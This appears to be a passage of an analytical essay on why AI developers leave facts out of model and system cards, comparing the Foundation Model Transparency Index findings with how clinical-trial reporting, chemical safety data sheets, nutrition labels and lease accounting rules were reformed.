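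The website for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) still lists the December 2025 edition as the latest, so the index can't yet show whether California's law or European enforcement has made companies disclose more.

### Companies that moved in opposite directions

On the Foundation Model Transparency Index, IBM's score rose from 64 in 2024 to 95 in 2025, while Meta's fell from 60 to 31. Both companies had access to the same templates and answered the same questions, so neither the model card's headings nor the index's new indicators can explain why their scores diverged. Of the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 and last and second-to-last in 2025.

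Some scores fell because companies stopped disclosing facts they had disclosed before. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its main model in 2025, so nothing replaced its earlier descriptions of what the model should refuse to do. Mistral's fall is harder to interpret because the researchers scored an open model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025. They also had to write the second report themselves, which tends to produce lower scores because they can't know what the company hasn't published.

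Customers may explain part of the pattern. A business that builds a product on a model takes on some of its risks, so it has reason to ask what is in the model. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, while Google, OpenAI and Meta averaged 36. The comparison is fair because all seven companies wrote their own reports. But the difference depends on three of the four business-focused companies, since the fourth, Amazon, scored only 39.

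Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) concludes instead that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it and less on industry-wide incentives. This is compatible with the incentive explanation if companies choose differently because they have different customers or more to lose. But some of the variation may come from what their leaders value, and calling those values incentives too would make the explanation impossible to refute.

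IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose almost everything on the list and stay in business. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI could do so without harming its business, because a company selling small models to cautious businesses probably has less to lose from being copied. IBM disclosed that it spent about $10 million on its Granite 3 8B model, which is tiny by the standards of the leading developers.

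Changes over time also suggest that incentives explain the gaps better than early formats do. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues scored 186 reports that developers published with their models, from 0 for no information on a topic to 3 for a detailed account. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later, though the first figure covers only four models. Hugging Face's template already had a heading for the subject in 2022, so a missing heading is a poor explanation for the decline. One person the researchers interviewed said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and companies didn't want to look bad.

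The format explanation fits bias even less well, because the original model card was largely about differences in performance between groups of people. Meta reported on bias in some detail for OPT, its 2022 language model, and for the first two versions of Llama, but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. An unnamed interviewee from a for-profit developer admitted that bias was something "we downplay" in the current political climate. The trend across the industry is less clear. Average scores for bias fluctuated from quarter to quarter, and rose from 0.32 to 1.09 between the second and third quarters of 2025.

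### Gaps that companies share

Some topics are missing almost everywhere, as the format explanation would predict. *ES-Trace* (2026) scored the cards of 26 code-writing models from 0 to 5 on each of 20 ethical sourcing topics. The average was 1.77, and 55 per cent of the scores were zero. Six topics, mostly about labour and social effects, were largely neglected, although the cards differed considerably between model families. None of the ten cards that Puhlfürß and colleagues examined explained how to interpret the model's predictions. None discussed trade-offs, such as giving up some accuracy for fairness, though guidelines on ethical AI often do.

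The original template had no heading for the working conditions of the people who label data and review harmful material. Only about 8 per cent of the reports that Reuel and colleagues scored covered these conditions. But companies may also prefer not to disclose poor conditions, and the researchers found no reliable methods for measuring them, so an honest developer with a better template might still not know what to write.

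OpenAI and Anthropic received the same mark on 85 of the index's 100 indicators. Two companies with their total scores would match on about 51 if their disclosures were unrelated. Some of the excess is expected, because certain facts are easy for any company to publish. The two may also imitate each other, or compete for the same customers and face the same lawsuits. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Frontier Model Forum, to which both companies belong, coordinates what they disclose.

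### Asking everyone the same questions

If missing headings cause the gaps, companies should fill them when asked. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, has asked firms that want to sell AI to public agencies to complete a FactSheet. The form, adapted from model cards and IBM's earlier format, has 23 open-ended questions. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed people from both the firms and the agencies.

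Vendors were more willing to explain what their products were for than how they were trained or how well they performed. Of the 39 FactSheets, 16 got the top mark for explaining the product's purpose, but 22 got the lowest mark for training data. Another count found that 21 gave no performance results, although vendors were asked for them on the form. Of those 21, 18 mentioned a way of measuring performance but gave no number. One vendor reported that its product cut the time needed to write reports by 70 to 90 per cent, which might attract a buyer but doesn't show whether the reports were accurate.

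The interviews explain some of this. Some vendors saw the form as a chance to advertise, especially since the coalition puts completed forms in a searchable registry. They also feared that competitors would use public records laws to get their answers. Others couldn't answer because they had built their product on somebody else's model and didn't know what had gone into it.

This study is close to a direct test of the format explanation, and it counts against it, because vendors often left headings on the form unanswered. However, most of these vendors were much smaller than the leading developers. The study also had no comparison group that received different questions, so it can't show how much the form added.

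Asking companies directly does get some of them to disclose more. When the index first asked companies to write their own reports, in 2024, they released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025 the index led some companies to describe for the first time how they protect their models from theft, and eight of the 13 now do. Among them were Anthropic and Google, which had both cited security as a reason for withholding other information. The researchers also supplied sample answers that year, and IBM copied their layout almost throughout. A clear format can evidently help a company that is willing to answer. But the questions came with a public ranking, so companies may also have answered to avoid embarrassment, and the two effects are hard to separate.

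### How the three tests turn out

AI documentation easily passes the test of an open early choice, since several groups proposed quite different formats in 2018.

Path dependence partly passes the test of whether adoption led to more adoption. Developers copied the name and the habit of publishing a card, and New York copied California's list of required items. Winecoff and Bogen also found evidence that people sometimes reuse text from older documents even when it describes a different system, which could spread omissions. But the section on usage alone has 97 different names, so developers can hardly be locked into a common set of fields.

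The evidence so far does not show that a better format lost because developers were already using an older one. Developers can add a section whenever they like, and the largest have added ones on monitoring, internal use and whether models recognise tests. Google added harmful manipulation to its safety framework, in line with the European code of practice. Better formats have been proposed, including Mamirov and colleagues' core of 20 to 30 essential fields, but most are too recent for their slow adoption to be much evidence of lock-in. Demonstrating lock-in would require finding developers who wanted to disclose more but held back because other companies used the usual format. The closest evidence comes from Tang and colleagues' interviews, in which some developers didn't know what to write, but others didn't want to reveal weaknesses.

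### How a loose format protects an omission

Incentives therefore explain the missing facts better than the early templates do. The format still matters because it affects how easily a company can defend leaving something out.

One vendor answered the FactSheet's question on training data by saying the data was "collected with proprietary methods". The coalition mainly checks whether forms are complete, and this answer counts as complete. The original model card format made a similar allowance for proprietary data, and California's law accepts a system card that doesn't describe the training data. A company can truthfully say it has published a system card even if the 200-page document omits a fact that critics want, and critics have no agreed list of required contents to cite. In the 2025 index, six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for information about the model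 itself, such as its size and design, although many of the companies with such gaps publish a model card or technical report.

Chae and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", in which a company discloses many figures that do little to improve safety. They expect selective disclosure to become harder if a model's card, use policy and licence must agree, and they suggest outside audits as a further check. That seems reasonable, but a precise format must also give companies a reason to fill it in.

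The Foundation Model Transparency Index has precise questions, and its researchers check the answers. In 2023 its founders hoped a public ranking would motivate companies to improve, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. In 2024, 74 per cent of the companies they contacted agreed to write a report, but in 2025, when the questions were stricter, only 30 per cent did. One company that refused said its team was too busy. Another said this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all do.

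A legal duty to answer a precise question might work better. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest studying whether vendors respond differently to open-ended questions than to precise requirements like those in New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which specifies how an auditor must measure bias.

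## How medicine corrected the reporting of clinical trials

Medicine has already tried using precise questions, public records and legal duties to get fuller reports from authors who had reasons to leave things out. In a clinical trial, researchers give some patients a treatment and others a placebo (a dummy treatment) or a rival treatment, usually assigned at random, and compare the results. Doctors learn about the trial mainly from an article in a medical journal. Until the 2000s, the people who wrote it could largely decide, after seeing the results, which ones to include and whether to publish at all.

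### What the articles left out

A trial of an antidepressant might measure patients' mood on several scales and at several dates. Suppose the drug does nothing, and each of 20 independent measures has a one in 20 chance of favouring it by luck. The chance that at least one will favour it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. Researchers guard against this by choosing one measure in advance to decide whether the treatment worked, and naming it as the primary outcome in the protocol, the trial's written plan. But a reader who has only the article can't tell whether its main result was the planned one.

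The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, has a fuller record of trials. A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in an application and specify exactly how it will analyse the data. It later submits the results of that analysis and the raw data, which the FDA's statisticians check for themselves. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared this record with the journals for 12 antidepressants. For the eight older drugs, it relied on paper copies of FDA records that the researchers' colleagues had obtained through freedom of information requests.

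| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article gave a positive result instead | No article found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 journal articles, 48 (94 per cent) reported positive results. By the FDA's count, only 38 of the 74 trials (51 per cent) were positive. The drugs still beat the placebo, but the articles made the benefit look about a third larger than it was. On a standard scale where zero means no better than a placebo, the average benefit was 0.41 in the articles and 0.31 in the FDA's records.

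In each of the 11 trials that journal articles presented as positive, the drug had failed on its primary outcome. Nine of the articles omitted that result and two placed it below a more favourable one. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies never submitted the 22 unpublished trials or journals rejected them. The problem extended beyond antidepressants. *Reporting bias in medical research* found examples for about 50 treatments across 40 conditions, though examples can't show how common the problem was.

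Articles often left out harms as well. *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding that more than half of the deaths and suicides in trials of psychiatric drugs were missing from the published reports.

Readers of AI system cards have a similar difficulty with tests that a developer leaves out. The antidepressant trials also suggest that it isn't enough for a regulator to hold the full record, since the FDA had it while doctors were prescribing based on the articles.

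### The CONSORT checklist

Medicine's first remedy was a checklist for authors. Two groups drafted proposals in 1994, which led to the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials, or CONSORT, in 1996. An international group of researchers and journal editors maintains the checklist and revised it in 2001, 2010 and 2025. The current version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), has 30 items and a diagram that shows how many patients joined each group, dropped out and were counted in the main result.

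To prepare the 2025 version of its checklist, the group gathered published criticisms of the old one, surveyed more than 300 people in three rounds and then held a two-day meeting of 30 experts. It deleted one item and added seven, including one on the authors' conflicts of interest. It also rewrote an item so that authors must now report any important change made after the trial began, including outcomes that nobody had planned to measure. Mitchell and colleagues, by contrast, left each developer to adapt the model card.

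Authors only have to follow CONSORT if a journal requires it. By 2019, 585 journals had endorsed the checklist. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 50 studies, covering 16,604 trials, that compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with those that did not. Authors in the endorsing journals reported 25 of 27 checklist items more completely. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that CONSORT improved reporting, because careful journals may be more likely both to endorse a checklist and to attract careful authors.

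A checklist for articles also does nothing about trials that are never written up. Even if every author had followed CONSORT perfectly, the 22 negative antidepressant trials would still have gone unpublished.

### Two decades in a separate document

The 2001 version of CONSORT had a single item on harms. In 2004 the CONSORT group published an extension with ten recommendations. Authors should, for instance, define each kind of harm, explain how they looked for it and report how many patients left the trial because of it. The method of looking matters because a patient asked only "Have you experienced anything abnormal?" may not mention a problem that a detailed questionnaire would bring out.

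The extension had little visible effect. *Reporting of harms data in RCTs* (Hodkinson, Kirkham and colleagues, 2013) compared seven studies that had checked almost 800 trials against it. In one study, none of 41 trials of blood pressure drugs had defined harms adequately, although all had appeared in journals that endorsed the main checklist. Most of the studies found that less than 20 per cent of trials had done so, and the highest figure was 59 per cent, for drug trials in five leading journals. Junqueira and colleagues compared trials from before and after 2004 and found only slight improvement.

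They give two practical reasons. Leading journals did not mention the extension in their instructions to authors, and some of its items combined as many as seven separate requirements. An author could therefore follow the familiar checklist, write a sentence or two about harms and never open the extension. This looks more like path dependence than most of the gaps in AI documentation do, because the early checklist concentrated on benefits and later authors kept using it. But a company testing its own drug also has a reason to say little about harms, and these studies can't separate the two explanations.

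In the 2022 update, Junqueira and colleagues merged the harms items into the main checklist, changing 13 existing items and adding three. Two thirds of the people they surveyed wanted the lists merged, although several worried that the combined list would be too long. CONSORT 2025 then adopted items on how researchers defined, looked for and analysed harms. It is too soon to know whether these changes have improved reporting. *Side-effects of MDMA-assisted psychotherapy* found that eight trials met a median of 50 per cent of the 2022 recommendations, but seven of the eight were published before the recommendations.

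### TRIPOD, the model card's medical relative

TRIPOD, which Mitchell and colleagues likened to their model card, is a 2015 checklist for studies of clinical prediction models. Such a model might estimate a patient's risk of heart disease from age, blood pressure and other facts. At the time, most were equations that a reader could copy out and test.

Machine learning made prediction models quicker to build and harder to describe. Researchers published at least 731 studies of prediction models for covid-19 in the first year of the pandemic. In *TRIPOD+AI statement*, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) replaced the earlier TRIPOD checklist with one that covers both regression and machine learning models. It has 27 main items, divided into 52 subitems.

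Some of the additions bring TRIPOD closer to the model card. Authors should describe any steps they took to make the model fair and report its performance for important groups of patients, with confidence intervals. The model card had asked for results by group six years earlier. On other points, TRIPOD+AI asks for more than the model card did. Authors have to give the study's registration number and say where to find its protocol, or state that there was no registration or protocol. If they don't know the answer to a question, they should say so. Authors can still ignore these instructions, but an editor can spot a missing statement without knowing anything about the study.

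Researchers maintain TRIPOD, and like CONSORT it depends on journals to apply it. *Machine learning in precision diabetes care and cardiovascular risk prediction* reports that several reviews found poor adherence to the 2015 version, especially in studies that used machine learning. That version did not cover some features of machine learning, which may partly explain the poor adherence. But authors also left out basic details that were already on the checklist, so the 2024 version won't fix the problem by itself.

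### Registration before the first patient

Trial registries help people find omissions that no checklist can prevent. Before a trial starts, researchers publish an entry with its purpose, design and planned outcomes. Anyone can later look for trials that never produced an article, or compare an article with the plan.

A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry that opened in 2000. Researchers rarely used it at first. In 2004 the ICMJE, an international committee of medical journal editors, complained that registration was still largely voluntary and that registries held only a small proportion of trials.

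In September 2004, the 11 member journals of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that they would consider a trial only if it had been registered by the time the first patient enrolled. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005, and older trials had until 13 September 2005 to register. A single journal with this rule might have lost good papers to its rivals, but 11 leading journals acting together could take that risk because companies that wanted doctors to read about their drugs had few equally good places to publish.

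*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) reports that trial registration rose by 73 per cent within five months in 2005. The registry had already been available for five years, so researchers evidently registered because they now stood to lose something if they didn't, not because they had been given a better format.

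In 2007 Congress went further than the journals, whose rule had applied only to people who wanted to publish. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act required researchers to register many trials publicly and to post basic results on ClinicalTrials.gov, whether or not a journal published them. The law therefore also covered companies that preferred to keep quiet about a failed trial.

Compliance with both rules has been patchy. Turner and colleagues wrote in 2022 that many journals that officially supported registration were still publishing trials registered late or not at all. More than $5 billion in fines had built up under the 2007 law, and they blamed the government's failure to collect them on a lack of political will.

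### Heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart and circulatory disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 per cent) published from 2000 onwards. None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication, and all of the later ones had.

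Kaplan and Irvin suspected that researchers could no longer choose their main result afterwards. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If the researchers had been able to present that as the main finding, between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials (48 to 56 per cent) would have looked successful, which is close to the earlier rate.

Tougher comparisons can't explain the drop, because 60 per cent of the earlier trials and 64 per cent of the later ones used a placebo. Unpublished results are also an unlikely cause, since the institute's largest trials are nearly always published in a journal.

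Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care has improved, which leaves less room for a new treatment to make a difference. The institute also became much more involved in designing and running the trials. With only 55 trials and several changes at around the same time, Kaplan and Irvin did not claim that registration had caused the drop.

The study also recorded only whether a trial had registered before publication, which may be years after the trial started. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so many of them must have registered when they were already under way. Researchers who register halfway through may still bind themselves if they haven't seen the results, but the study can't show what happens when everyone registers before the first patient joins. Its findings also may not apply to trials that drug companies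 run for themselves.

### Outcomes switched despite registration

By 2015 a reader could look up the planned outcomes of most major trials, but few people did. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in autumn 2015. For each of the 67 trials, they compared the article with the protocol, or with the registry entry if no pre-trial protocol was public. Each check took between one and seven hours.

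Goldacre and colleagues found undisclosed differences in 58 of the 67 articles (87 per cent). The articles correctly reported 76 per cent of the planned primary outcomes and 55 per cent of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 outcomes each without identifying them as new. CONSORT allows researchers to change their plans if they disclose the changes, and Goldacre and colleagues counted disclosed changes as correct.

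The 87 per cent includes trials with minor departures as well as serious ones, and the team did not judge whether any departure mattered to patients, so the figure is not the share of trials with misleading conclusions. More worryingly, 13 of the articles (19 per cent) left out at least one planned primary outcome altogether.

The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. *The Lancet* printed 16 of its 20, after an average delay of 150 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. All five journals were listed as CONSORT endorsers, but the *New England Journal* replied that it had never required authors to comply and that any interested reader could compare the article with the plan. *JAMA* considered registry errors mainly a matter for the people who ran the registry. Both journals also cited lack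 of space, a weak argument given how many unplanned outcomes the articles included.

The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* made a better argument, that planned outcomes sometimes turn out to be badly chosen and that registry entries are often vague or out of date. The team found some support for this in a trial whose two registry entries and protocol each listed a different set of planned outcomes. But when a plan is poor, researchers should change it openly, which is all that CONSORT requires.

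Registration did make the check possible. Only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol dated before the trial began, so the team had to rely on the registry for the other 38. Before registries, outsiders would have had little to compare those articles with. But the journals had nobody whose job was to make the comparison before publication. The FDA's statisticians do that job for new drugs, and a company that wants approval can't ignore them.

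### What changed for antidepressants

In 2022 Turner and colleagues repeated their comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA had approved between 2008 and 2013. Of the trials of these drugs that were not positive, 47 per cent (7 of 15) had led to an article that agreed with the FDA, compared with 11 per cent (4 of 37, on the 2022 count) for the older drugs. The journals still exaggerated the average benefit, but by 0.05 instead of 0.10 on the same scale. For the two newest drugs, the articles and the FDA agreed on every trial.

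Turner and colleagues' list of trials suggests that registration helped improve reporting. Eight of the 15 negative trials had a registry number, and all eight appeared in journals, although two appeared only in a joint article that used a different method of analysis and reported a positive result. Six of the seven trials without a registry number were never published. Five of those six tested vilazodone, so the pattern could reflect that drug's history. The unregistered trials were probably also older, and companies may have become more open over the same years for other reasons. Antidepressants had attracted lawsuits and a lot of bad publicity, and Turner and colleagues accept that reporting might have improved without any new rules.

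A registry can show that a trial like those six exists, but someone still has to notice that its results are missing and be able to act.

An article can report the planned outcome and still mislead readers by its wording. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* examined 105 antidepressant trials, including the original 74. It found 15 negative trials whose articles did not omit or switch outcomes to make the result positive. Five of those articles still concluded in the abstract, the part busy doctors are most likely to read, that the drug worked.

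Turner and colleagues favour a newer arrangement, the registered report, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and makes a preliminary decision to publish before the researchers have any results. Authors then have much less to gain from a flattering outcome, and editors can't prefer one. By late 2021, more than 300 journals in various fields offered registered reports, but the major medical journals had been slow to adopt them.

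## How chemical, food and accounting formats were corrected

Medical journals could refuse to publish unregistered trials, but no editor had similar power over chemical manufacturers, food companies or corporate accountants. Regulators and accounting boards had to correct the formats in those fields. In all three, at least some specialists knew what was missing for a decade or more before the format changed.

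### Chemical safety sheets

A safety data sheet describes a chemical's hazards, how workers can protect themselves and what to do in an emergency. In 1983 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, ordered manufacturers of hazardous chemicals to supply one. OSHA listed the information each sheet had to contain but did not specify the order, headings or wording. *Hazard Communication* (2012), the OSHA rule that set a format, explains that many manufacturers were already writing such sheets in their own way and OSHA wanted to spare them the expense of rewriting them. California's legislators made much the same choice when they let AI developers put the required information in their existing cards.

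Readers then had to cope with the variety of safety data sheets, which at one hospital ranged from one page to 65. In 2004 the hospital's safety director told a US Senate subcommittee about a laboratory spill there of two gallons of xylene, a flammable solvent. The ventilation system spread the vapour, and twelve employees went to the emergency room. A laboratory worker found the sheet for xylene but could not find the instructions for spills. She mopped up with rags of a kind known to catch fire by themselves, put them in a plastic bag and left it in the incinerator room.

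Many sheets were also wrong or incomplete. Kolp, Williams and Burtan (1995), in *Assessment of the accuracy of material safety data sheets*, had an industrial hygienist and a physician check 150 sheets against standard references. Most sheets had adequate first-aid advice, but slightly less than half had accurate advice on protective equipment or a correct list of exposure limits. A study OSHA commissioned in 1991 covered the same topics with very similar results, so the two may describe the same sheets. It rated 37 per cent of the sheets accurate on health effects and 11 per cent accurate in all four areas it scored. Another study examined 678 sheets for lead and a group of solvents, all known to harm reproduction, and found that 421 did not mention the reproductive system.

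Even an accurate sheet could be hard to understand. In one test, 91 unionised factory workers in Maryland understood about two thirds of the health and safety information. The figure for all workers was probably lower, because the volunteers knew they would have to read, which gave poor readers a reason to stay away. The sheets were difficult partly because firefighters, doctors and safety engineers also used them and needed technical details. Manufacturers also feared lawsuits for failing to warn of a danger, which made the sheets longer and more complicated.

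OSHA commissioned its first study of the accuracy of chemical safety data sheets soon after 1987. By November 1991, Congress's own auditors at GAO had also reported on the subject, in *OSHA Action Needed to Improve Compliance With Hazard Communication Standard* (1991). In 1990 OSHA had asked the public whether a standard order of information would help, and most of the nearly 600 replies were in favour. The chemical industry's trade association then led the development of a voluntary format with 16 sections. By 1996 most members of a government advisory group wanted OSHA to endorse it, but OSHA only allowed companies to use it, and many kept their own formats.

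The persistence of the old sheets is closer to lock-in than anything researchers have found in AI documentation, since a practical and well-known alternative failed to displace them for years. It is less certain that the alternative was better for readers. In one experiment, workers at a large laboratory learned about equally well from the 16-section format, an older two-page OSHA form and a short international card, though the OSHA form worked best for questions about spills. A second experiment, at a petrochemical company, also found no overall difference between formats. But both experiments tested what people learned from a single sheet, and a fixed order should help most when someone needs to find one fact quickly in a binder of sheets from different manufacturers.

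International trade did more than the accuracy studies to bring about the change. A company that exported a chemical often had to write a different sheet for each country. In 1992 a United Nations conference called for a single worldwide system, which a UN committee adopted ten years later. OSHA proposed its own version in 2009 and issued the final rule in 2012, 29 years after its first rule. The agency estimated that the new rule would cost $201 million a year, bring health and safety benefits worth $250 million, and save or earn businesses another $507 million. The US Chamber of Commerce supported it.

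The rule made the 16 headings compulsory. Hazards and first aid come near the beginning, before chemistry and toxicology. One section lists 18 physical and chemical properties, such as the temperature at which a vapour can ignite. A manufacturer can no longer leave out a property without comment and must either fill it in or state that the information is unavailable or does not apply.

OSHA predicted that the rule would prevent 43 deaths and 521 injuries and illnesses a year, but the best evidence that safety data sheets change behaviour predates the new format. In a 1992 survey of 1,120 employers, almost 30 per cent said they had replaced a chemical with a less hazardous one because of something on a sheet.

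OSHA admitted that a standard format does not directly make the information accurate, though it expected errors to become easier to spot. Many sheets still contain errors. The BlueGreen Alliance's *New Analysis Finds 30% of Chemical Safety Data Sheets Tested Include Inaccurate Hazard Warnings* covers more than 650 sheets. The alliance campaigns for stricter chemical rules and measured accuracy differently from the 1991 study, so the two figures don't show whether sheets have improved. Manufacturers may also still withhold an ingredient's identity as a trade secret if the sheet discloses this. In Europe, where chemical law has brought better data, *Risk communication for protection against hazardous substances in the workplace* criticizes the sheets for becoming much longer and recommends less information, better suited to the people who assess risks at work.

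### Trans fat and added sugar

The Nutrition Facts panel, which Congress required on many American foods in 1990, originally had lines for total fat and saturated fat but none for trans fat. Most trans fat in food came from partial hydrogenation, a process that turns vegetable oil into a semisolid fat useful for baking and frying. A shopper comparing butter with a hard margarine would see that the margarine had less saturated fat, but not how much trans fat it had instead.

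Experts disagreed about how much this mattered. In 1995 a panel concluded that the evidence linking trans fat to heart disease was inconclusive. The institute that set up the panel was largely financed by food and chemical companies. Other researchers published strong objections, according to *The Lipid–Heart Hypothesis and the Keys Equation Defined the Dietary Guidelines*, a history of the subject. That same year, the American Heart Association began a programme that let manufacturers put its healthy-heart mark on margarines containing trans fat. In 2003, as the evidence of harm grew, the FDA ordered companies to add a line for trans fat to food labels, starting in 2006.

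Companies then changed many of their recipes. *Trends in Trans Fatty Acids Reformulations of US Supermarket and Brand-Name Foods* (Otite, Jacobson and colleagues, 2013) followed 270 products that contained at least half a gram of trans fat per serving in 2007 and were still on sale in 2011. Manufacturers had reduced the trans fat in 178 of them (66 per cent), and the average for all 270 fell from 1.9 to 0.9 grams per serving. The study began a year after the label changed, so it missed any earlier changes. The decline had nearly ended by 2011, with the average falling by 30 per cent in the first year but by only 3 per cent in the last.

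Companies' recipes also followed the wording of the rule closely. The FDA lets products with less than 0.5 grams of trans fat per serving list "0 g" on the label. Of the 178 improved products, 146 ended up below that limit, and half of those still contained partially hydrogenated oil. Otite and colleagues analysed three such products in a laboratory and found an average of 0.3 grams of trans fat per serving. Someone who ate four servings a day of foods like these would consume 1.2 grams, though every label showed zero. The oil was in the ingredients list, but shoppers had to know what to look for.

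Restrepo (2020), in *Intake of trans-fats among US youth declined from 1999–2000 to 2009–2010*, found that the level of trans fat in the blood of American children and teenagers fell by an average of 61.9 per cent over the decade, which shows that they were eating much less of it. The label change was not the only cause. New York City passed a ban on partially hydrogenated oil in restaurant food in 2006, the year the label changed, and *Trans Fatty Acid Intakes and Food Sources in the U.S. Population* mentions restrictions in other cities and states. The level of a trans fat that occurs naturally in cattle also fell by 60.5 per cent, almost as much as that of one common in hydrogenated oil, which is hard to explain by changes in food manufacturers' recipes alone.

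The supermarket data are somewhat better evidence that the label had an effect, because a ban on trans fat in restaurant food does not apply to packaged doughnuts. Still, a manufacturer that had found a new oil for its restaurant customers could easily use it in everything else, and bad publicity about trans fat would have affected sales with or without a label.

Evidence from Canada points the same way but has a similar weakness. Trans fat made up 7.1 per cent of the fat in Canadian mothers' milk in 1998. After Canada introduced labelling in 2003, researchers measured 6.2, 5.3 and then 4.6 per cent in three consecutive five-month periods ending in January 2006. *Systematic review of dietary trans-fat reduction interventions* rates this study only "fair". Each measurement used different mothers, the first came five years before labelling, and Canadian companies were also under pressure to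 meet voluntary limits.

The FDA eventually stopped relying on the label. In 2015 it decided that partially hydrogenated oil was no longer generally recognised as safe and gave most manufacturers until 2018 to stop using it.

Sugar posed a different problem, because the label had a line for it but combined naturally occurring and added sugars. If a pot of sweetened yogurt contained 20 grams of sugar, 8 from the milk and 12 added by the manufacturer, the old label showed only the 20. The manufacturer knew how much it had added, but a shopper couldn't work that out from the label. A 2016 FDA rule introduced a separate line for added sugars, and large manufacturers had until 2020 to comply, three decades after Congress passed the original law.

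### Leases that companies kept off the balance sheet

A balance sheet lists what a company owns and what it owes. Suppose a company leases a machine and promises to pay 100 at the end of each year for five years. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a payment of 100 a year from now is worth 100 / 1.05, or 95.2, today. The payment after that is worth 100 / 1.05², or 90.7, and so on:

95.2 + 90.7 + 86.4 + 82.3 + 78.4 = 433

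The company has in effect borrowed 433 to use the machine. But under the old accounting rules, it had to show that debt only if the lease was much like buying the machine. Otherwise the lease was an "operating lease", and the company recorded only the rent of 100 each year. If it had also borrowed 200 from a bank, its balance sheet would show borrowings of 200, although it was committed to paying amounts worth 633.

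Companies disclosed the future payments in the notes to their accounts, but only as a total, in this case 500, without converting them into a debt. Some investors never read the notes, and those who wanted the debt figure had to estimate it. *IFRS 16 Leases Effects Analysis* (2016), by the International Accounting Standards Board, which writes the accounting rules for much of the world, describes a common shortcut of multiplying the annual rent by eight. For this machine the shortcut gives 800, almost twice the correct figure.

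The main American regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), was among those who knew about the problem. In 2005 it estimated that US public companies had about $1.25 trillion in leases missing from their balance sheets. The IASB later counted $2.86 trillion in future lease payments at some 14,000 listed companies worldwide.

The IASB also looked at six retailers that had gone bankrupt or into liquidation. In the five years before its collapse, the American electronics chain Circuit City reported average debts of $50 million. Its operating leases, converted into debt, came to about $3.3 billion, or 66 times as much. At the British chain Woolworths, leases were 11 times reported debt. Readers could learn little about these obligations from the balance sheet alone. The IASB chose these retailers because they had failed, so the comparison can't show that heavy leasing causes failure.

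The SEC's staff recommended new rules, which investors had wanted for years, according to the *Topic 842 Post-Implementation Review* (2024) from FASB, the board that sets American accounting standards. FASB and the International Accounting Standards Board worked on the change together. They published three rounds of proposals, received more than 1,700 letters and held hundreds of meetings. In early 2016 they issued two similar standards, ASC 842 and IFRS 16, which took effect for listed companies from 2019, 14 years after the SEC's estimate. Almost all leases longer than a year now appear on the balance sheet as debts.

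The boards could have asked for better notes instead, which would have been cheaper. The IASB rejected that option under the heading "Disclosure is not enough", and some experimental evidence supports its view. IASB's *Academic literature review* (2026) describes a test in which 46 finance students advised a company on whether to lease more equipment, which it could not really afford. All of them received the same facts, but half saw the existing leases in the notes and half saw them on the balance sheet. Those who saw the leases on the balance sheet were significantly more likely to advise against leasing more, which was the right advice. This was one small experiment with a single imaginary company, but it suggests that where a fact appears in a document can matter. A 200-page system card has many places where readers could miss a fact.

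The effect on company accounts was large. The IASB's *Review of academic literature* (2025) cites a study of 74 European companies in tourism and related trades whose liabilities rose by an average of 31.3 per cent when they adopted IFRS 16. In Australia, 84 per cent of 622 listed companies reported a lease debt in 2024, and it made up half of their total debt on average. Some researchers doubt that the change was worth the trouble, because skilled investors could already estimate part of the lease debt from the notes to the accounts. American companies advertised an average of 4.5 extra accounting jobs each while they prepared for the change. Both boards have since reviewed their standards. According to Bloomberg Government's *Lease Accounting Rules Cost More Than Expected, US Review Finds* (2025), the American board found that its standard gave investors more useful details but had higher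 running costs than expected. In July 2026 the IASB (2026) decided to look for ways to cut the costs of IFRS 16.

Companies still have a lot of room for judgement. The debt of 433 would be 458 at an interest rate of 3 per cent, or 399 at 8 per cent. The debt also depends on how long the company expects to keep the machine. If the contract ran for three years with an option to extend for two more, and the company didn't expect to extend it, the debt would be 272.

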